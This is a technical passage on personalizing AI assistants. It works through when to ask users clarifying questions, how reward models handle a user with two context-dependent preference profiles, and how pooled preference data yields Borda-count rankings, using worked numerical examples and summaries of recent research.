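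The limits in the table also assume an accurate reply. If the reply is wrong one time in five, perhaps because the user skimmed the question, asking adds 0.7 points at p = 0.5 instead of 1.5. At p = 0.75 it adds less than 0.3. At p = 0.95 it adds nothing, because even after the reply "studying" there would be an 83% chance that the user is working, so the assistant would still give the terse answer.

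One reply can serve several requests, though. If the context lasts for five requests, a single question at p = 0.75 adds 5 points, and repeating it before each request would only annoy the user. How soon the assistant should ask again depends on how quickly contexts change. Suppose, as before, that the user has a 10% chance of moving from work to study between requests and a 30% chance of moving back. Asking again before the next request would add only 0.4 points if the user had just said "work", but 1.2 points if the user had just said "studying".

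### How many questions to ask

A user may have many unstated preferences about one answer, and an assistant can ask about a few and infer the rest. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this choice. Each user belongs to one of two clusters with opposite preferences on n yes-or-no features. Users in one cluster start with all zeros and those in the other with all ones, and each feature then flips with probability ε. The tool asks about k features, guesses the others, and gets B of them wrong. The user's utility is

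n − k − B,

so a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

With ten features, the formula gives these averages:

| Share of users in the larger cluster | Chance that a feature flips | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 40% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 10% | 8.2 | 7.4 |

With equal clusters and little noise, one reply reveals a lot about the other nine features, and a second question isn't worth asking. With a lot of noise, each reply reveals little about the other features, so even one question isn't worthwhile. When there are more features to guess, asking two or more questions can be best.

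When 90% of users belong to one cluster, the tool does best on average by asking nothing and giving everyone what the majority likes. It then gets nine of ten features right on average for users in the larger cluster, but only one for users in the smaller cluster. The same can happen with one person's rarer context. If only one in ten of the example user's requests came from studying, a question would add 0.4 points. An assistant that loses 0.5 points for each question would never ask, and it would give terse answers in every study session.

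Park and colleagues therefore also examine objectives that give extra weight to the worst-served users. They tested these objectives on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Four questions maximized average utility. As the weight on badly served users grew, the best number rose to nine and then to ten, which left the tool nothing to infer. In the theoretical model, however, each question subtracts a full point of utility, so asking about everything leaves every user with zero, and the best number eventually falls again as the weight grows. The model also assumes that the tool has an accurate picture of the whole population and that questions burden everyone equally.

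Real preferences rarely fall into two opposite clusters. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses other users' complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together, such as a liking for detail and a liking for worked examples. In one version of their system, CAPE, each new user belongs to an unobserved type, as in a latent-class model. After each reply, the system updates the probability of every type by Bayes' rule, then picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the user's type. In the paper's example, it next asks a user who rejects a conversational tone about formal definitions, and a user who welcomes one about humor. The version in the main comparison uses linear regression instead of types.

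With five questions, CAPE's responses reached 80.8% on a scale where a generic response scores 0 and a response based on the user's full profile scores 100. A language model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions reached 68.5%. Asking nothing and assuming that every user has the population's average preferences scored about 75.5%, so CAPE's five questions added about five points. Choosing each question based on earlier replies saved roughly one question compared with choosing questions at random.

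The gain was small partly because the test was hard. Each simulated user cared about only two to four criteria, so many questions were about things that did not matter to them. An assistant that already has the example user's two profiles needs far less information, since it can identify the right one from a single reply. But even an assistant with a long history of the user may still need to ask. Bose and colleagues point out that the same user may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology, so past conversations may not show what the user wants from a new kind of task. Poor questions can also make responses worse. The researchers cite earlier tests in which 29% of leading models' attempts to elicit preferences led to responses that suited the user less well than generic ones.

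### When users cannot say what they want

The example user can easily say "I'm studying", but many people would struggle to describe the tone they want in an email. Park and colleagues suggest asking about something concrete that goes with the preference. A tool could ask whether an email should open with a greeting or go straight to the subject, instead of asking whether it should be polite.

Another option is to show the user examples. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, which generates a pool of candidate answers (20 texts or 40 images in the tests with people) and asks the user to compare pairs of them. UserAlign models the user's preferences as unknown weights on the answers' features, as in a logit model. In each round, the user compares the answer that currently looks best with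 the one that could beat it by the largest margin under any weights that fit the user's choices so far. Each choice rules out the weights that would have implied the opposite choice. The process stops when no answer could beat the current favorite by more than a set margin.

The researchers tested UserAlign with 960 people recruited online. Each went through a fixed number of comparisons and then judged the selected answer against the model's default one. These are the percentages of people who preferred the selected answer when they chose according to their own tastes:

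| Task | Comparisons | Random answer | Randomly chosen pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 43.8 | 73.3 | 79.2 |
| Food advice | 10 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 85.8 |
| Images | 10 | 42.3 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| Images | 20 | 42.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

Most of the gain came from asking for comparisons at all, and choosing the pairs well added about 2 to 9 points. A session lasted about seven and a half minutes on average. Users may accept spending that long on the main character of a video game, but not on an explanation of one function.

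UserAlign treats every choice as correct, on the grounds that people have clear and stable preferences within a short session. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, judgments repeated three days apart implied an error rate of one in five for people with a single profile. At that rate, five choices in a row would all be correct only a third of the time. Choices made within a few minutes of each other are probably more consistent. If no weights fit all the choices, UserAlign uses the ones that fit best.

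A question can influence a preference as well as reveal it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds on a standard proof that a free question cannot make an assistant do worse on average, because the assistant can still do what it would have done without the reply. The proof assumes that the question changes only the assistant's information. If people construct some preferences at the moment of choice, a question may also change what they want.

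A question that omits the best option can leave even a user with firm preferences worse off. Suppose the user is reading up on a topic an hour before a meeting, so that terse, medium and long answers are worth 2, 2.5 and 2 points. An assistant built around two profiles asks, "Short answer or full explanation?" Either reply leads to an answer worth 2 points. At p = 0.5, the assistant would have given the better medium answer if it hadn't asked, and the user would have avoided the interruption. Offering "something in between", or letting the user answer in their own words, prevents this loss.

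### Assistants that do not notice what is missing

An assistant can work out the value of a question only if it notices that something is missing. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 130 incomplete requests to an agent that operates a phone. The agent could infer some missing details, such as the user's usual restaurant, from the simulated user's history of 3,051 activities, but only the user could supply others, such as the number of guests tonight.

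The seven agents asked too few questions. On average, a task had 0.89 details that only the user could supply, but the agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but completed only 47.7% of the tasks the way the user wanted. In some failures, the agent recognized that a detail was missing and guessed. In others, it never treated the detail as a decision. For example, one agent booked a round trip on the dates the app had filled in by default.

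The researchers then gave two agents a separate clarification phase before acting, in which they looked for ambiguities that the history could not resolve:

| Agent | Clarification phase | Tasks completed as the user wanted | Necessary details requested | Requests that were necessary | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
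| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

The phase raised the share of user-dependent decisions that Claude Sonnet 5 got right from 64.8% to 77.8%, and all of the gain came from details that only the user could supply. It also required about eight extra messages for each additional task completed. Those messages are worthwhile if a failure means the wrong flight, but not if it means an explanation that is a paragraph too long.

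More history helped the agents infer details, but it did not make them better at noticing what only the user could tell them. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant past events, and the full history added nothing further. With more history, the agents also asked fewer questions, and a larger share of those questions were necessary. But of the details only the user could provide, Qwen3.8-27B requested 33.6% with no history and 21.2% with all of it. A long record of terse answers could mislead an assistant in the same way, by making a preference look settled when the user has just changed context.

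The burden on the user depends on which questions an agent asks and when, as well as how many. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how often an agent may interrupt and adds penalties for questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have avoided. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments by Adamczyk and Bailey in which the effect of an interruption on people's work depended on when it came. "Short answer or full explanation?" therefore burdens the user less right after the request, when the user is waiting for a reply anyway, than 20 minutes into a longer job, after the user has turned to something else.

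### What people want when a preference is uncertain

Assistants with a memory face the question in a slightly different form, because they have to decide whether to rely on what they remember. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, distinguish three situations. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it. It is uncertain if the evidence is partial or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. Annotators read 500 dialogues in five languages and chose among responses that handled the remembered preference differently. Three annotators judged each dialogue, and their choices divided as follows:

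| What the response does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks an open question | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Acknowledges a change and updates | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People clearly disliked questions about settled preferences, and the researchers count such questions as errors. When a preference was uncertain, 82% of the annotators' choices were responses that asked, checked or offered options, with almost no difference among the three. However, the annotators may have underestimated how burdensome questions are, because they were judging dialogues that language models had written about invented users and did not have to answer the questions themselves.

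Dey and colleagues used these results to define which strategies are acceptable in each situation. They then tested eight models on 25,006 turns of conversation with 250 simulated users. When the models wrote their own responses, they used an acceptable strategy in 83.1% of cases with an established preference, 36.9% with an uncertain one and 47.9% with a revised one. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 62% when the preference was uncertain. Across all eight models, 59% of responses to an uncertain preference mainly acted on it. Many of these also contained a question, but counting every response that included an acceptable strategy raised the 36.9% only to about 48%.

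The models did much better when they could choose from four ready-made responses, two of them acceptable. When a preference was uncertain, they picked an acceptable response 82.4% of the time, though this overstates the difference because guessing would score 50%. When the researchers told the models which strategy to use, 93.1% of the responses to uncertain preferences were acceptable. The models could therefore ask a suitable question, but they usually didn't on their own.

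Prompting barely helped. The researchers tried five remedies, which changed the share of acceptable responses by these numbers of percentage points:

| Remedy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on when to use each strategy | −0.8 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| A correct summary of which preferences are uncertain | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before responding | −1.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
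| Worked examples | −3.4 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| The best of five responses | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

Even telling a model that a preference was uncertain had almost no effect. Worked examples helped most with uncertain and revised preferences but did the most harm with established ones, which suggests that the examples made the models more cautious in general rather than better at telling the situations apart.

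The researchers also examined the internal activations of four models with public weights. A simple classifier using these activations was 80.5% accurate at identifying which of the three situations applied, compared with 33.3% by chance. A second classifier was 70.0% accurate at predicting which strategy the model was about to use, compared with 20% by chance. But the two signals were almost unrelated, and removing or amplifying the signal for the situation hardly changed the models' behavior. The models seemed to represent the uncertainty without using it to choose a strategy.

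Dey and colleagues therefore trained the connection directly. Their basic reward averaged three scores: whether the strategy was acceptable, the quality of the response, and whether a simulated user accepted it. To this they added 0.1 times

Link = −KL( P(strategy | h) ‖ Pref(situation) ).

Here h is the model's internal state over the first eight tokens of its response. A classifier uses h to estimate the probability of each strategy. Pref is the distribution of the annotators' choices in that situation. KL measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they match, so the reward increases as the estimated probabilities get closer to the annotators' choices.

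Averaged over the three situations, the four models used an acceptable strategy in 48.0% of responses before training. Reinforcement learning on the basic reward raised this to 55.5%, and adding Link raised it to 65.5%. It rose to 66.5% with an additional term that rewarded the model for changing strategy when the researchers altered its internal representation of the situation. Performance was lower on users unlike those in training, but Link reduced this drop from 11.5 to 6.5 points. The share of responses the simulated user accepted rose less, from 43.5% with the basic reward to 48.0% with Link. Training therefore works better than prompting, but a third of the responses still used an unacceptable strategy.

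The three situations describe how a preference changes over time, and a user with two profiles does not quite fit any of them. If the example user asks for a long explanation one evening, an assistant that decides the preference for terse answers has changed will get the next morning's request wrong. It would do better to ask once whether the user wants more detail only when studying or all the time, and to store the reply with its context. Benchmarks such as TANGLE and MemPABench address the separate problem of whether assistants apply a stored preference in the right context.

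### Alternatives to a direct question

A conditional answer serves both contexts at once. The assistant can put the terse answer first and the full explanation below it, under a heading that identifies who needs it. The user gets the preferred answer in either context and only has to skip or scroll past the rest. If this takes less effort than replying to a question, the conditional answer is better. A medium-length answer, by contrast, suits neither context perfectly. Conditional answers work well for text on a screen, but an agent cannot book both an aisle and a window seat for one passenger.

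Confirming a guess takes the user less effort than answering an open question. "I'll keep this short, since you're at work. OK?" needs only a yes or no, and if there are two profiles, the assistant can infer the right one from a "no". But a busy user may agree without thinking. If the user lets a wrong guess pass 30% of the time, the average loss at p = 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.3 × 4, or 0.3 points. Confirmation is therefore the better choice only if it burdens the user at least 0.3 points less than an open question would.

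The assistant can also act on its best guess and let the user correct it. Suppose that a wrong first answer and the correction together cost the user k points. If the user always corrects mistakes, the value of this reversible trial, for p of 0.5 or more, is

4 − (1 − p) × k.

With k = 1.5 and a question that costs 0.5, the options compare as follows:

| Probability of work | Act, with no correction possible | Ask first | Act, then accept a correction |
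|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.63 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.93 |

Asking is best when the assistant has no idea which context applies, and trying is best once it has a reasonable guess. The advantage of trying disappears if users leave bad answers uncorrected. At p = 0.75, a user who corrects only half of the mistakes would get about 3.3 points from the trial, less than from the question. Some mistakes are also too hard to correct. If the assistant has sent an email to the wrong person, k may be so large that asking is better even at p = 0.95.

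Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into a method called REVOIR, which estimates the value of asking first and the value of acting and being corrected later. On ambiguous factual questions, they compared conversations in which the assistant's answer was final with ones in which a simulated user could correct it. With a small language model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible. The other methods asked more questions even though the user would have corrected their mistakes.

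REVOIR also did well when its actions were final. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. Without them, it roughly matched that assistant while asking one eleventh as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real users, who may be less willing than simulated ones to correct every mistake.

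## Averaging rewards compared with switching between them

Equal weights on a work profile and a study profile can mean that the user wants something in between. They can also mean that the user wants one or the other and the model cannot tell which. Researchers call both kinds of model mixtures, but the formulas differ. Let w(k) be the weight on profile k and r(k, A) the score that the profile gives to answer A. Averaging the rewards predicts

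P(A over B) = σ( Σ over k of w(k) × (r(k, A) − r(k, B)) ),

while switching between the profiles predicts

P(A over B) = Σ over k of w(k) × σ( r(k, A) − r(k, B) ).

LoRe, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses to model annotators, differs from a latent-class model only in that its weights are inside the logistic function σ instead of outside.

### One set of weights, two predictions

Suppose half of the example user's requests come from work. The averaged scores for terse, medium and long answers are again 2, 2.5 and 2, so the medium answer scores highest, although it isn't the top answer in either profile. The averaged model predicts that the user will pick medium over terse 62% of the time. The switching model predicts 55%, the average of 18% at work and 92% when studying.

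With three quarters of requests from work, the averaged scores are 3, 2.5 and 1. The terse answer leads the long one by 2 points, which gives a predicted probability of 0.881 that the user picks it. The user actually picks it with probability 0.741, so a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to that comparison gives a gap of only 1.05. That gap implies a mild preference for terse answers, although the user has strong and opposite preferences of 4 points each in different contexts. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe the same effect among annotators who disagree, where a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

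Once the medium answer is included, no set of three scores fits the user's choices. The log-odds are 0.54 for terse over medium and 1.04 for medium over long, so a single set of scores would put terse over long at 1.58, but the direct comparison gives 1.05. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that, in general, a single reward can reproduce the choices only if the log-odds around every cycle of options add up to zero. Here they add up to 0.53.

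Training returns scores anyway. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the fit brings predicted probabilities as close as possible to the actual ones, giving more weight to the pairs that appear more often. If the user compares all three pairs equally often, the result is:

| Comparison | Averaged rewards | Switching, which is how the user chooses | Best single reward |
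|---|---|---|---|
| Terse over medium | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| Medium over long | 82% | 74% | 70% |
| Terse over long | 88% | 74% | 78% |

### When the average is the right thing to maximize

An assistant that knows both profiles but cannot tell which one applies should still average the scores when it picks an answer. The expected value of an answer is the weighted average of its scores, whichever formula describes the user's choices. Picking the answer the user is most likely to choose would be a mistake because, with equal weights, the medium answer has the highest average score but is the least likely choice under the switching model, at 18%.

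In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for a population. They argue that a system that cannot observe a user's type should maximize the average reward over types. Their argument also applies to one person if contexts take the place of types.

Averaging loses reward when the context can be known. Recognizing the context adds as much as a truthful reply to a question, which is 1.5 points per request when work and study are equally common and 1 point when three quarters of requests come from work. In the second case, averaging loses points only in study sessions, where the user gets an answer worth nothing.

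Averaging also requires scores on a common scale, which separately fitted profiles may not have. Suppose the user chooses more erratically when tired in the evening, so that the fitted study scores shrink by half, to 0, 1.25 and 2. With equal weights, the averages become 2, 1.875 and 1, so the terse answer now scores higher than the medium one, even though the user values the answers exactly as before. Switching between the two fitted profiles would still predict the choices correctly, because its predictions include the erratic evening choices.

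### Pooled choices and the Borda count

Standard training methods do not quite average over differences between people, although Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) write in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that they "simply average over" them. If they did, a developer who cannot observe the context could get the best available compromise by fitting one reward to the pooled choices.

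Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It may be the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator received, or the day of the week. They prove that a single reward fitted to such data ranks answers by their Borda count,

BC(A) = average over B of P(A over B),

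which is the answer's average rate of winning against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, scores that can take any value, and comparisons that cover every pair equally often.

The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, each answer's predicted wins, summed over all opponents, must equal its actual wins (apart from a small correction if the training penalizes large scores). An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of the win rates.

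The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century, gives a candidate one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the rule favors broad acceptability over strong support. The size of an answer's lead matters only to the extent that a larger lead makes it win more reliably.

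An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs shows how far the fitted reward can depart from the average. Option A is worth 10 points in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest. Option B is worth 3 points in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, and option C is always worth 2. A has the highest average, at 6 points compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and it also beats each of the others in 60% of contexts. But B beats C in 90% of contexts, which gives B the highest Borda count, so the fitted reward ranks B first.

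For the example user, the two rules disagree over a narrow range. The fitted reward puts terse first once work accounts for 59.4% of requests, while the average score does so at 62.5%. At 60%, medium should come first because its average score is 2.5, compared with 2.4 for terse. But the fitted reward puts terse first because its average win rate against the other two answers is 55.9%, compared with 55.3% for medium. This mistake lowers the average score by at most about 0.13 points.

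The problem gets worse when the user chooses more consistently. If the user never made an error, terse would have the highest Borda count as soon as work passed 50%, a loss of nearly half a point. Ordinary errors help show how strong each preference is. At work, the user picks terse over medium 82% of the time but terse over long 98% of the time. Without errors, both figures would be 100%.

The ranking also depends on which answers the user compares. In the 60% case, the fit ranks terse answers first if each length makes up a third of the answers on offer, but it ranks medium answers first once long answers make up more than about 40%. Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. After estimating each group's rewards, they found that a different mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking in 20% of the questions and the top choice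 in 136 of them.

The theorem's assumptions exclude a worse case, in which the user compares only terse with medium answers at work and only medium with long ones when studying. In the resulting data, terse and long each beat medium by 1.5 points. A single reward fits these data perfectly but ranks terse and long equally, even though terse is worth 2 points more on average if three quarters of requests come from work. The cycle test cannot detect this error because the user never compares terse with long.

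### When the average can be recovered

The fitted reward and the average reward rank answers identically if hidden context acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases where each answer's deviations from its average are independent of the other answers' and follow the same well-behaved distribution. Both conditions fail for the example user, because long answers gain value exactly when terse ones lose it, and the medium answer's value never varies.

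In general, anonymous comparisons do not determine the average reward. Consider someone who prefers a terse answer to a long one by 2.5 points on 80% of occasions and the long one by 12 points on the other 20%. Like the example user, this person picks the terse answer 74% of the time, but on average the long answer is worth 0.4 points more to them. No method that uses only the 74% figure can distinguish the two users. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this result for error-free choices, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to choices with errors.

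*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that pooling preserves any ranking on which all contexts agree. If a user prefers a correct explanation to a wrong one both at work and when studying, the fitted reward will also be higher for the correct one. *AllotNet* (2026) warns that the Borda count can rank a dominated option first, but it cannot do so when another option is better in every context.

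Worst-case losses are much larger than the example user's loss of at most 5%. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, divide the best possible average value by the value a training method achieves, and ask how large this ratio can get. If scores run from 0 to 4, as in the example, their formula implies that any method that uses one comparison per person will, for some population, achieve at most about 48% of the best average. Standard reward learning has a worse guarantee than the best method, and its worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with the strength of preferences when training also keeps the language model close to its starting point.

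Shirali and colleagues recover the average by having every type of user judge each pair and keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. If the example user compared terse with long once in each context, the two choices would agree only 3.5% of the time, and the agreements would split evenly between the two answers, so the method would correctly give an average gap of zero when the contexts are equally common. In a test with three simulated types who preferred short, medium and long texts, the method raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. But for a single user, the method requires a record of which choice came from which context, and a developer with that record could learn the two profiles separately and do better than the average.

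A cheaper method needs only pairs of choices by the same person. From these, Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance V of the reward gap and correct the averaged prediction:

P(A over B) ≈ σ(d) + ½ × σ″(d) × V,

where d is the average gap and σ″ the second derivative of σ. This works for mild variation. For the example user, with a gap of 2 and a variance of 12, it turns a prediction of 88% into 40%, when the correct figure is 74%.

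### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should at least reveal where hidden context matters. Their distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other, it outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have more than one peak. The spread represents variation across contexts and does not disappear with more data.

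A summary measure, r², gives the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers).

For the example user, with three quarters of requests from work, a model that learned the exact distributions would have an r² of 0.27. Terse and long answers would each have a variance of 3, and the medium answer a variance of zero. These variances correctly identify the answers whose value depends on something unrecorded, but they don't show that terse answers are good exactly when long ones are bad, because the method treats the two scores as independent.

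The researchers tested the method on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Models trained on the original data could tell from the prompt which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a jailbroken answer, one that complies with a harmful request, to a safe one:

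| Training labels and type of reward | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions judge an answer by the bottom 1% of its score distribution. Without this rule, the two distributional models scored the jailbroken answer higher 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the single-score model did. Combining the labels also lowered r². In the mean-and-variance version, it fell from 0.77 or more to 0.53. In the ten-score version, it fell to 0.41, but it was already 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone, so a low r² means little without a comparison.

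Caution makes sense when a possible context makes an answer dangerous, but it would serve the example user poorly. Terse and long answers can both be worth 0, so a cautious assistant would always give the medium answer and lose half a point per request when three quarters of requests come from work. In a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the three researchers says the method is mainly useful for detection, and that high variance is a reason to examine the data and try to represent more of the context.

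Later work by Fang and colleagues improves the distributions by setting their absolute scale. They point out that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute size of the spread. This does not affect the measure r². They add two labels for each answer, recording whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. If 84% of judgments place an answer above 1 and 50% place it above 3, a normal distribution must have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 2. In their experiments, language models or other reward models supplied these labels, so the accuracy of the scale depends on those models.

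A normal distribution still has only one peak, but modeling a user with two profiles requires two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) learns reward distributions that can have several peaks and compares them with repeated human ratings of the same answers. The ratings often formed clusters instead of scattering around a mean, and the model produced several peaks more often for answers that polarized the raters. The clusters came from different annotators, so they are not evidence that one person has several profiles.

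Other researchers try to separate the contexts. *AllotNet*, a model of how people allocate humanitarian aid, addresses the theorem by using several sets of preference weights and a gate that takes recorded circumstances as input. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns a set of reward functions that split on each pair of responses in about the same proportion as the annotators, and trains a separate policy for each function. For the example user, three functions that favor terse answers and one that favors long ones would come close to the observed split, but someone would still have to decide which policy answers the next request.

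### A lower bound on the error of one reward

Shen and colleagues also give a formula for the error that a single reward cannot avoid. If the choices come from K groups, its average loss is at least

2ρK × (average over prompts of the variance of p(k) across groups) + H.

Here p(k) is group k's average probability of preferring one answer to the other, and H is the loss of a model that is given the group. The diversity assumption requires every group to account for at least a fraction ρ of the choices on every prompt.

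The example user has two groups, work and study, and ρ is 0.25. For the comparison of terse with long, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018, and their variance is 0.232. The bound is therefore 0.232 + 0.090, or 0.32. The lowest loss a single reward can achieve is 0.57, so the bound holds but is loose.

The diversity assumption is strong because it must hold for every prompt. If the user asks for help with exam questions only when studying, the work context's share of those prompts is zero. This makes ρ zero, and the bound reduces to H even for prompts that come from both contexts. The pooled reward still makes errors on prompts from both contexts, but the theorem no longer gives a minimum size for those errors.

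The stated formula is also flawed because it averages each group's probabilities over pairs of answers before taking the variance. If both answers are independent draws from the same language model, as in Shen and colleagues' setup, each group prefers the first answer with an average probability of exactly 0.5. For the example user, 0.982 for terse against long and 0.018 for long against terse average to 0.5 in both contexts, so the variance is zero. Taking the variance separately for each pair, as in the calculation above, fixes the bound, and the rest of the proof still works.

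### What soft router weights mean

A router's weights blend preferences if they multiply scores, as in ArmoRM, and represent uncertainty about which profile applies if they multiply choice probabilities, as in MiCRo. The two kinds of weight should respond differently to evidence. Suppose a router gives the work and study profiles equal weight, and the user then picks a terse answer over a long one. If the weights represent uncertainty, the weight on work should rise to 0.98 for the rest of the session. If the user really is halfway between the profiles, perhaps reading up on a topic before a meeting, they are about equally likely to pick either answer, so one choice should barely move the weights.

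The weights a router learns inside the logistic function are not probabilities. Suppose a developer fixes the example user's two profiles and trains a blending router on pooled comparisons of terse with long, three quarters of them from work. To reproduce the 74% preference for terse, the router has to give work a weight of 0.63 rather than 0.75. The blended scores are then 2.53 for terse and 2.5 for medium, almost a tie, although terse would lead by half a point with the true weight of 0.75.

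Uncertainty about a user's context can lead to a blended answer when preferences are converted into scores. Reinforcement learning and programs that pick the best of several drafts usually need one score per answer. The switching formula gives only the probability that the user prefers one answer to another, and there may be no single set of scores that reproduces those probabilities. Developers therefore often average the heads' scores using the router's weights. With equal weights, this produces a medium answer for both a user who wants one and a user whose context is unknown. It is the best answer for the first user, and asking about context would only interrupt them. For the second, it is a hedge that the assistant should drop as soon as it learns the user's context.

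## Whether choice data can show which model is right

Sometimes no amount of data on a user's choices can show whether to fit one noisy profile, two profiles or continuous weights. Data identify a model if an unlimited quantity of them would single it out as the right one. The pairwise comparisons that developers usually collect often don't identify one. Even when the data do identify a model, one person may never make enough choices to show which model is right.

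### What pairwise comparisons leave open

Suppose a user has two exactly opposite profiles. Terse, medium and long answers are worth 4, 2 and 0 points on half of all occasions, and 0, 2 and 4 on the other half. A terse answer then has a 98% chance of beating a long one under the first profile and a 2% chance under the second, which averages to 50%. Every other pair also averages to 50%, so the user leaves the same record as someone who picks at random, or someone whose opposite preferences are twice as strong. Adding more kinds of answer would not help, because the two profiles would cancel out in those pairs too.

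A menu of three answers separates these users, because the user picks the medium answer 12% of the time with either profile, while someone choosing at random picks it 33% of the time. In 2018 Flavio Chierichetti, Ravi Kumar and Andrew Tomkins studied equal mixtures of two logit models. They proved that choices from pairs alone do not determine the two sets of scores, but choices from pairs and triples do, and they gave an efficient algorithm for recovering the scores. Because their result assumes that there are exactly two profiles and that each applies half the time, it does not show how to find out whether a person has two.

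In 2025, Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues made a related argument about training data for language models. If each annotator supplies only a limited number of binary comparisons, the data will not reveal how preferences vary among annotators, even with infinitely many of them, but rankings of three or more answers will, even if the rankings are incomplete. An assistant could act on both results with little extra effort by occasionally showing a user three drafts instead of two.

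### Several comparisons in one session

Comparisons reveal more when several come from the same session, which is why the clumping test works. Suppose the probability p that the user picks terse over long varies between sessions. One comparison per session reveals only the average of p. Two comparisons per session also reveal the average of p², and m comparisons reveal the averages of all powers up to p^m.

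A model with two profiles has three unknowns here: the value of p in each profile and the share of sessions that come from work. Three comparisons per session are enough to estimate them. (Birnbaum's true-and-error model needs only two, because it gives both profiles the same error rate.) But some continuous distributions of p have the same averages of p, p², and p³ as the two-profile model, so these data could not show that the two-profile model is right.

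Four comparisons per session could. For the example user, p is 0.982 at work and 0.018 when studying, so the average of

(p − 0.982)² × (p − 0.018)²

is zero. Multiplying out the brackets gives powers of p no higher than the fourth, so four comparisons per session reveal this average. It is positive for every distribution in which p sometimes takes another value, including every continuous one. The argument assumes that the user's preference stays fixed during a session and that errors are independent.

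How many sessions this takes depends on how far apart the profiles are. One useful statistic is the share of sessions in which the four comparisons split evenly, two for each answer. The following table compares two-profile users with users whose lead for terse over long follows a normal distribution with the same mean and variance:

| User | Even splits with two profiles | Even splits with a normal distribution |
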